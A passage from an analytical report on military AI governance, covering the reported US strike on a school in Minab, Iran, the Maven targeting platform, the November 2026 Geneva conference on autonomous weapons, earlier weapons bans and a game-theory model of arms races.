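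Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media reported around 150 deaths the next day and soon afterwards 168, but in April the local prosecutor put the final figure at 156. The prosecutor's count included 120 pupils, 73 of them boys, although many news reports call it a girls' school. By April the figure of 168 had become a symbol, and Iran's footballers later wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup.

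President Trump at first blamed Iran, but Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) points out that footage showed a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that American investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and the targeting data still listed it as part of the base.

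Several safeguards could have caught this. The table draws on Associated Press reporting and two second-hand accounts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises one by CNN. Most of the details come from unnamed officials.

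| Safeguard | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | By 2017 walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base; a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings |
| Intelligence analysts | In 2019 an analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database |
| List of protected sites | The list was out of date, and staff cuts stopped the work of updating it |
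| Civilian-harm specialists | The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one; no specialist reviewed the site |
| Alerts in the targeting platform | Officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to notice that the intelligence was stale or inconsistent, but it did not |

The information about the list of protected sites comes from Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. He lost his job after protesting the center's dismantling, so he has a grievance, but he is not alone in his view. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of the remaining center as "a shell on paper" with no budget or authority.

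### What Maven did

Maven, a platform built by the American company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources and uses AI to flag objects of interest, which human analysts are supposed to check. Its appeal is that there are far more images than people can review. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a satellite company's technology chief estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

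*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude in Iran, through Maven. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. The war began the day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, but suggesting targets to people did not breach the company's ban on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

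Erfan's article lists overreliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts, although its headline claims that the Pentagon blames AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people, and explains that human reviewers would normally have looked over each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but nobody has established whether they did.

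The two explanations are compatible. The false entry in the database was a human error, not one Maven created. But Maven helped cut target vetting from hours to minutes, which made it possible to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Errors already in the data become more dangerous when software speeds up every step except checking. A person with an hour to vet the target might have looked at a recent photograph and noticed the error.

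Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike, according to Erfan, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. So the check was technically possible, but probably nobody had asked for it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, as saying that militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

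A strict requirement to verify targets with recent images, whether a person or a machine proposed them, might have saved the children in Minab. Better rules on autonomous weapons would not have saved them, because people chose the target. A legal review of the Tomahawk would not have helped either, since the missile seems to have gone where its operators sent it.

### Nine months without a published finding

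After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab strike by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after it happened.

A lack of information does not seem to have caused the delay. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version of the report in April. In June, Trump said "Mistakes are made", but also said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the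 Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information.

According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to keep the report closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News is openly hostile to the administration, but the report did stay closed. It also cites a July CNN report that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, which is designed to find out why the military's intelligence was wrong.

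The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions in September. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it also concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building. The crew could have aimed at the building believing it was military, after others had done too little to find out what it was, so the conclusion need not mean that anyone intended to kill children. According to Crust News, the mission held that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

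"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The UN's conclusion is still more persuasive than the American dismissal, because the mission published its reasoning and the Pentagon has not. Human Rights Watch had already reached a related conclusion in March, arguing in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which humanitarian law requires.

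### Secrecy hides care as well as indifference

Without the Pentagon's help, outsiders could identify the missile used at Minab from video, see the playground in satellite images and name the dead. But they could not find out how the target was approved, which matters most for judging whether anyone cared about harm to civilians.

When officials began to talk, they said that an analyst had noticed the school years earlier, that someone had built warnings about old data into the targeting platform, and that an office had been working to update the list of protected sites. They also said that others had ignored the warnings and cut the office. Until these leaks, outsiders could not tell from the Pentagon's silence that it had safeguards, or that those safeguards had not worked.

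The same caution applies to secret weapon reviews. A government that publishes nothing may have rejected a dozen weapons on ethical grounds, or it may never have held a serious review. Outsiders can't tell which from its assurances either, because a careless government can make the same statement as easily as a careful one.

Other states therefore have little reason to accept such assurances in place of a treaty, even when they are true.

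The timing of secrecy can also be evidence. Hiding how software recognises a radar protects a weapon, but a military that holds back a nearly finished report until after an election is more likely to be protecting its leaders. We can learn something from that delay about the leaders' attitude to accountability, but not much about what the officers who approved the strike believed in February.

### Ways to make the checks visible

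The easiest step is for states to publish how they review weapons without publishing the results. They could disclose who conducts a review, which tests they require and which software updates trigger a new review. This would help countries that have no procedure and reveal little to an enemy, but it would not show that a government follows its own procedure. The Pentagon's directive, for example, sets out a detailed public procedure, but outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies it.

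A government would reveal more by reporting how many weapons it reviewed, rejected and approved with conditions each year. If it approved every weapon for twenty years, people could reasonably ask whether the reviews were serious. There might be an innocent explanation, since good lawyers often persuade engineers to fix a weapon before the formal review. A government could also pad the totals with easy cases, so someone with access to the files would have to check them.

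Legislators are the obvious candidates to oversee secret military AI. Deeks suggests that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. She argues that Congress should at least require regular reports on how agencies use AI. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

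The Minab case supports her proposal but also shows its main weakness. Congress already requires reports on autonomous weapons, but they need not cover Maven, which isn't one, so a broader law would fill a gap. However, more than 120 House Democrats had asked whether Maven identified the school as a target, according to Military Times, and months later Congress still had no full account. A duty to report works only if legislators are willing to punish a refusal, for example by withholding money. A fixed deadline would help because missing it would clearly break the law. In countries where the legislature does not control the army, such as China and Russia, reporting to it would achieve little.

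Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies can act as a check on the government, because it needs their help and they may see things that the public can't. An ally could refuse to share intelligence until it knew how the United States verifies targets. A large ally could plausibly do this, but a country that depends on American protection may not want to ask. Companies have knowledge and some leverage, but after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, other suppliers will probably hesitate to use that leverage.

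Lewis's proposal is less ambitious and probably more useful. He thinks the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. A military that investigated a sample of its strikes would learn how often its software and its officers were wrong. It could publish the error rate and the number of strikes checked without revealing code or sources. Such figures would have been especially valuable for Lavender, because they would have tested the claim of 90% accuracy against what happened in Gaza.

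All of these remedies need staff. In February 2026, the month the war began, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

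## The November 2026 review conference: how a treaty mandate was lost

The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the expert group's three-year mandate. Supporters of a binding treaty had a large majority and a text that the experts had adopted by consensus ten weeks earlier, but they secured only a mandate to draft an instrument that might not be a treaty.

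### What the experts agreed in September

The experts' main achievement was an agreed description of the weapons, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under that description, a lethal autonomous weapons system is a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

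The wording is a compromise. India, Japan and Singapore kept the word "identifying". The description in the December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE on LAWS did not mention loss of life. This one does, which was a concession to the states that had insisted on "lethal", including Russia and the United States. States that wanted a wide definition got the words "capable of".

According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, treated weapons sent against a group of targets almost the same way as the Pentagon's directive does. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category still fits the description of an autonomous weapon. The similarity probably made the text easier for Washington to accept.

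Sari sees a problem in another late change. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The final text refers to components "operating together". In den Bosch said the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program may check it and a weapon somewhere else may attack it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. On a literal reading, each part could belong to an autonomous weapon simply because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon, possibly including some decision-support software.

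The rest of the text is less specific. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that it affirmed humanitarian law and related prohibitions, required control and human judgment to ensure compliance, and included measures on risk and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript. France's delegate thought it confirmed the two-tier approach. But Türkiye put on record that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties states already had. On that reading, the first tier prohibits nothing that was legal before. In den Bosch also did not mention a ban on weapons that target people, which the ICRC had requested just before the session.

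Governments could agree on human control because the text does not settle the main legal dispute. The American delegate praised the paragraphs explaining why control and human judgment are necessary to comply with humanitarian law, although the United States still denies that control is a legal duty. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", so a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch might be exercising enough control.

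### What the final text left out

The text changed a good deal in the last days of the session. In August the ICRC (2026) had urged governments not to weaken the July draft's description of the weapons. The document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that the chair suggested changes to that paragraph on 31 August and circulated a revised draft of the whole report on 3 September, the day before the session ended. On the last day he asked delegates to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline. The report is officially dated 4 September, but *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in Arab News, 2026) reported that countries reached agreement on the 5th.

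Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had gone. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations. France listed further gaps:

- legal reviews of weapons that someone has modified;
- limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission;
- technical standards for testing;
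- how to apply accountability in practice.

The United States also said that work on the review of modified weapons was unfinished, but explained that the group had run out of time. This is compatible with Austria's account, since late changes use up time. The unfinished work leaves a serious gap for any army that retrains its weapons' software during a war.

The experts recommended that the conference endorse their text, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Human Rights Watch thought the report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

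### Four proposals for the next mandate

| Proposal | Who wanted it | Time | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast treaty | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Slower treaty | Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee on the subject | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Open legal form | France | No period named | An "instrument" of unspecified status |
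| Non-binding text | United States | Five years | A text without legal duties |

The first two proposals would both have led to a draft protocol, and they allowed similar negotiating time despite their different deadlines. Schialer's plan, which Løvold reported in October, allowed 30 days of negotiation, five more than the seven states had asked for. The experts had also used 30 days of formal meetings to produce their text.

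France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate "could be" to negotiate a future instrument, but that France would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining binding and political commitments. The seven states' deadline was partly a response to fears of endless discussion. Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing. Panama suggested that if the group only repeated its old mandate, it should meet for at most five days.

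The United States proposed the slowest route. In September its delegate asked for "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", with more sessions each year and subgroups for particular legal and technical questions. Governments would also voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law. These are reasonable ways to improve a text, and the exchanges might reveal something about governments' secret reviews of weapons. But the plan would have postponed any decision about a treaty until after the next US presidential election.

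Russia wanted even less, telling the same meeting that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". India asked for time to "continue deliberations" and to compare how states apply the agreed text at home. So even before the conference, at least two governments besides the United States preferred a mandate without treaty negotiations.

### Where Britain, France and Germany stood

Two news summaries of *Guardian* coverage differ on the position of the large European powers. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations* lists Britain, France, Germany and the United States among the states that resisted being bound. Bot Mutiny's earlier summary is similar but also lists European states as open to a protocol.

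Britain and France differed in their own statements. Britain called for a mandate that built on the experts' results, had "broad support" and preserved consensus, but it did not mention negotiations or a protocol. France was willing to negotiate, but did not insist that the result be binding. Neither told the preparatory meeting that it opposed a binding treaty.

Germany's position is harder to determine. Panama referred to a working paper by Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore, and wanted to explore one of its options, which relied on the CCW's article on new protocols. Belgium was also one of the seven states seeking a protocol within a year, so the paper was probably not an attempt to rule out a protocol. But France and Germany had promoted a non-binding political declaration in 2018, so they may well settle for a non-binding text again.

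BriefTea's grouping is therefore too simple, at least for France. A French delegation that accepted negotiations with an open result was much closer to Austria than to Russia. But none of the three was pressing for a binding treaty the way the seven states were, which made it easier for the majority to give up the word "protocol" when bargaining became difficult.

### A dispute over who may speak

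The conference nearly failed before delegates discussed weapons. Two annual CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia had refused its consent unless the meetings restricted observers, which are organisations that attend without being parties.

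Russia wanted to limit observers to one speaking slot at the end of the day and require them to speak in a "non-politicised manner". If any state complained that an observer had broken this second condition, the whole slot would end. The main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that the conditions would take power from the conference president, and the United States opposed them too.

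Russia had used the same kind of objection in May 2023, when observers had to leave an expert session. This time it had more to gain from delay, because the conference had only five days. On Monday 16 November it blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports.

The dispute may have been about Ukraine, autonomous weapons or both. The EU does criticise Russia at these meetings, as Russia complained. The two earlier meetings concerned other weapons, which suggests that Russia did not invent the quarrel just to stop a treaty on autonomous ones. Whatever the motive, the delay left less time for bargaining and favoured the states that were content with no result.

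When delegates did discuss autonomous weapons, support for a treaty was strong. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number of states in favour at 98 in the headline of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up 77% of the 128. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan, while only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

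### From a protocol to an instrument

The drafting took place behind closed doors, and Løvold has given the most detailed public account of the wording. He openly favours a treaty, so his descriptions of motives should be read more cautiously than his record of the text shown on screen.

| Time | Wording | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | States would begin drafting a treaty |
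| Thursday evening | Brackets around "negotiate" and "protocol", with weaker alternatives | Nothing agreed |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Still a treaty, with new rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol" | Some provisions could be non-binding, but a treaty remained the default |
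| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | No default form, but some elements had to be binding |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing had to be binding, but the text had to contain limits |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions | No stated duty to negotiate or to include limits |

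By Thursday evening, every operative part of Schialer's proposal was in square brackets, which mark words that delegates have not agreed on. The alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate", which had been in the expert group's mandate since 2023, so choosing it would have come close to renewing that mandate.

The argument over "clarify" and "codify" was about what a protocol could contain. To codify law is to write down rules that already exist. A protocol that only codified humanitarian law could still be useful, because it would settle disputes about what the law requires, and a state that joined could no longer deny that it had accepted a particular rule. But it could not include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, because existing law contains no such ban. The wording resembles what the United States had asked for in September, when its delegate wanted more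 work on how existing rules apply, but outsiders can't confirm who proposed it.

Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" weakened the mandate most, because a CCW protocol is a treaty, while an instrument can also be a declaration or a set of guidelines. In the intermediate versions, the "presumption of a protocol" would have obliged opponents to argue for something weaker, and "binding and non-binding elements" would at least have guaranteed some legal duties. Once those phrases were dropped, supporters had to win the argument for a treaty again at a later meeting.

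The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the attention it received suggests. Negotiating implies that governments bargain over a text they intend to adopt, while elaborating can mean technical drafting. But mandates to "elaborate" have led to treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. Unlike the autonomous weapons mandate, the cybercrime mandate named a convention as its goal.

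Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" because its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, but a government that wants a deal can usually send new instructions within five days, so the explanation may instead have been a way to refuse without giving reasons.

Removing "prohibitions and restrictions" affected the content again. With those words, even a non-binding text would have had to name things that armies should not do. Without them, states could satisfy the mandate with a description of existing law and a list of good practices. (The full title of the CCW begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions", so Russia was objecting to the terms of a treaty it had joined decades ago.)

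### The mandate that remained

The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with the work due to finish in 2028. They left the instrument's legal form to a later CCW meeting, which will also decide by consensus. Any party can therefore prevent the instrument from becoming a protocol, even if the experts produce a text that would work as one.

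The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one because the experts must now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. A complete draft is harder to ignore than a list of elements, and it would show more clearly which governments object to which rules. But the parties did not promise that the draft would bind anyone or prohibit anything.

The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, interpreted the outcome hopefully. He said that 128 states had agreed to start drafting, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief also saw progress and thought a treaty was still possible. AFP's story in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), also presented the outcome as a first step.

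Thöni also said the work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which ones states may regulate, according to Sputnik's *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), a Chinese-language story from Russian state media. That sounds much like a two-tier approach, but delegates had just deleted the words that would have required one. Thöni may have been describing what he hoped the group would do. The agreed phrase does not prevent the group from taking that approach if no party objects. Sputnik announced in its headline that countries had agreed to produce a regulatory agreement within two years, and mentioned disagreements in the story without naming Russia.

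Campaigners were much more critical. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots warned that delay would put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle was disappointed by the lack of urgency.

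"Empty" fairly describes the mandate's legal commitments, but it is a little too strong for the mandate as a whole. Governments can still use it to draft a treaty if their positions change before 2028, perhaps because of an accident, a ceasefire in Ukraine or a change of policy in Washington. The campaigners are right that nothing in the mandate makes such a change more likely. Their argument about delay is also persuasive, because armies will keep adopting these weapons during the two years, and governments are usually reluctant to ban weapons they have already bought.

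### How much was Russia's doing?

Press reports differ on who was responsible for the softened result. The Associated Press story in Arab News attributes it to Russia, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes it to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The sequence of drafts helps to separate the effects of each country's opposition.

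Russia was responsible for the lost time at the start and, if Løvold's account is right, for the last two changes. The text on the screen at 2 a.m. still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to those words. If Russia had accepted that version and no other state had objected, the conference would have produced a noticeably stronger mandate.

Even that version was not a treaty mandate, because the majority had already given up the guarantee of a binding result to win over both Russia and the United States. American opposition alone would probably have defeated a treaty mandate, since the United States had a veto and wanted a non-binding text. Türkiye also opposed a binding instrument. So Russia largely determined how weak the final wording was, but a treaty mandate would probably have failed even without Russian opposition.

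This is somewhat uncertain because the United States never had to object alone. A government that is the last obstacle to an agreement attracts much more criticism than one of several, and it may give way. Washington joined the consensus in September after winning changes to the text, so it can compromise. But in 2025 it voted against even a non-binding General Assembly resolution, along with only five other states, which suggests that isolation does not trouble it much.

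### The case for and against consensus

Because the conference decided by consensus, these objections were enough to block the mandate. Under a two-thirds rule, supporters would have needed 86 of the 128 parties, and they probably had them. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW has changed from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible". She thinks this invites exploitation, because any state can gain leverage by withholding its agreement. An example is the dispute over observers, which many other international bodies would have settled with a vote on Monday morning.

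Critics also point to the CCW's record. The *Guardian*, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is nearly right, though the parties adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. They last added restrictions on how armies use a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

Defenders reply that rules on autonomous weapons are worth little unless the countries that build them take part. South Korea told the preparatory meeting that including all the major states keeps the work practical and effective, and Japan wanted rules that could command consensus. Even South Africa, which wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, warned against moving the subject to another forum because it feared this would deepen the divisions. In den Bosch presented the September report as evidence that consensus can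 still produce results.

The defence is a strong reason to keep the major powers in the negotiations, but a weaker reason to give each of them a veto. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one, refused to join, and kept every legal right it had. The veto therefore protects Russia's ability to stop other states from making a treaty under the CCW's name, rather than its freedom to use its weapons. A government might still value that ability highly, because a treaty can create a stigma that also affects non-members.

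The convention itself is less rigid than the practice of deciding by consensus. Under Article 8, the provision that Panama wanted to explore, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference to consider it. Russia could not prevent that conference, but it might still be able to block a protocol there, because the article requires states to adopt one "in the same manner" as the original convention, which they adopted without a vote in 1980. Lawyers could argue about whether that phrase requires consensus, and a majority that tested the question would risk a serious quarrel with the major powers.

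The supporters also had a veto in November, but they accepted two more years of talks in Geneva. Austria, which had said that more deliberation would solve nothing, could have rejected the final wording and let the conference end without a mandate. That would have left the CCW with no group working on autonomous weapons and forced supporters to decide at once whether to negotiate elsewhere.

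## Earlier weapons treaties and the problem of checking compliance

Governments have twice given up on reaching consensus in the CCW and banned a weapon through a separate treaty. They banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. All three joined the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, but it bans a weapon they had little use for. Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than with any of these, because a software setting is harder to recognise than a mine.

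### Three bans by two routes

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | CCW protocol, by consensus | Talks led by Canada, outside the UN | Talks led by Norway, outside the UN |
| Time from first talks to agreed text | Under two years (1994–95) | 11 months (1996–97) | 15 months (2007–08) |
| What members give up | Use and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer |
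| Members | About 110 | 166 in November 2025, now just over 160 | About 110 |
| United States, Russia, China | All three | None | None |

Sweden and Switzerland first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but CCW experts took up the idea only in 1994. The United States resisted until shortly before the review conference in autumn 1995, then changed its policy and cancelled a rifle-mounted laser it had been developing. China also accepted the ban, although a Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser for export.

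The protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and the lasers that dazzle people temporarily, even though these can sometimes damage eyes. States reached consensus in 1995 because the ban was narrow and no major army depended on the weapon.

Mines were different, because armies had laid them for decades. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened their rules on mines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999.

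Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then lie on the ground like mines. When the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway started separate talks. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions but agreed to give them up during the final conference in Dublin. The resulting treaty lets members fight alongside allies that have not joined, which made it easier for NATO countries to accept.

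Both outside treaties were quick because governments that disliked a ban could not block it. They could only stay out.

### Did the countries outside change?

The countries most able to build blinding lasers joined the protocol banning them, so there are few countries outside it to study. No army is known to have used the banned lasers on any scale. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the protocol worked, because armies had little reason to want these weapons in the first place.

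There is much more evidence on mines. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the campaigners' yearly survey, counted 31 states outside the treaty. It lists only 12 of them as developing, producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines, and only four of those (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) as apparently active. The United States is not among the 12, and it used almost no anti-personnel mines in its long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

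The treaty did not cause all of this. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Egypt says it stopped producing and exporting them in the 1980s (UNODA, 2025). Public campaigning probably influenced some governments before there was a treaty to sign, and others may have found mines less useful.

Restraint has also been weakest in war. ICBL-CMC reports that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022 and that Myanmar's forces have increased their use. The United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024, apparently ending its export moratorium. The United States has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it broke no treaty by sending them, but Ukraine is a member and had promised not to acquire any.

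Casualties have risen too. Manufactured anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people in 2024, three times as many as in 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts total casualties for 2025 at 6,929 or more, the highest since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production of mines.

The record on cluster munitions is similar. After its 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States went many years with only one known cluster munition attack, in Yemen in 2009. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, saying political conditions had made export approval hard to get. Stigma seems to have influenced the United States even though it never joined the treaty banning them. But Russia and Ukraine, also outside the treaty, have used cluster munitions heavily since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

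### Leaving under threat

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. It had no cluster munitions, but it wanted the option of using them against a Russian invasion.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country wanted to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

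Only five of the treaty's 166 members withdrew, but they were among the members most likely to need mines, so their decisions are better evidence of how the treaty holds up under threat than those of dozens of members with peaceful borders. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

The treaty's rules may have encouraged the five to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This rule is meant to stop governments from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

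A member that waits until it is at war to leave the treaty cannot do so until the war ends. Ukraine is in this position, so it has tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, which ICBL-CMC considers unlawful. The survey also found growing signs that Ukraine has used anti-personnel mines, but could not establish how many.

The departures do not show that these governments had stopped caring about civilians or had never cared. In September 2025, after giving notice that it was leaving the mine treaty, Finland joined the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. When they decided that the treaty's disadvantages were too great, all five governments also left openly, by the procedure they had agreed to, instead of staying in and cheating.

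### Why two states may both arm

A numerical example shows how the "prisoner's dilemma" that the Dutch defence minister described can lead two states to build weapons that both would rather do without.

Suppose A and B are rival states deciding whether to build autonomous weapons. If neither builds them, each gets 0. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 2, which accounts for money, accidents and civilian deaths. If only one state has the weapons, it gains an advantage worth 5 and its rival loses 5. If both have them, the advantages cancel out and each state ends up with -2.

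| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
| **A arms** | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by arming and 0 by holding back. If B arms, A gets −2 by arming and −5 by holding back. Arming is better for A by 3 points either way, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both held back.

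Both governments in this example care about the harm, which is already included in the loss of 2. Both would accept a ban they could rely on.

Different numbers can change the result. In this example, a state's gain from arming is the military advantage minus the cost, whatever its rival does.

| Situation | Advantage | Cost | Gain from arming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 2 | +3 | Both arm |
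| The weapon is not very useful | 1 | 2 | −1 | Both hold back |
| Stigma and domestic law add 4 to the cost | 5 | 6 | −1 | Both hold back |
| The same stigma, but the threat of war doubles the advantage | 10 | 6 | +4 | Both arm |

The second row resembles the case of blinding lasers, and the third resembles the case of mines for most members of the mine treaty. The fourth row shows how a government can abandon a ban without changing its moral views.

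The table assumes that both states feel the stigma. If only A does, A holds back, B arms, and A ends up with −5. Poland and the Baltic states saw their position roughly this way, since Russia had never accepted the ban. For the same reason, appeals to conscience don't reassure governments that distrust their rivals, even when those governments share the moral concern.

Restraint can also hold if cheating is likely to be caught. Return to the original numbers and suppose that each state holds back unless it catches the other arming, in which case it arms too. A cheat who escapes detection gets 3, and one who is caught ends up in an arms race worth −2. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth on average:

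3 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p* = 3 − 5*p*.

This falls below 0 when *p* is greater than 60%. Above that level, two states that trust the inspections can both hold back. But good inspections do not guarantee restraint, because a state that expects the other to arm will still arm.

### How much inspection a state can tolerate

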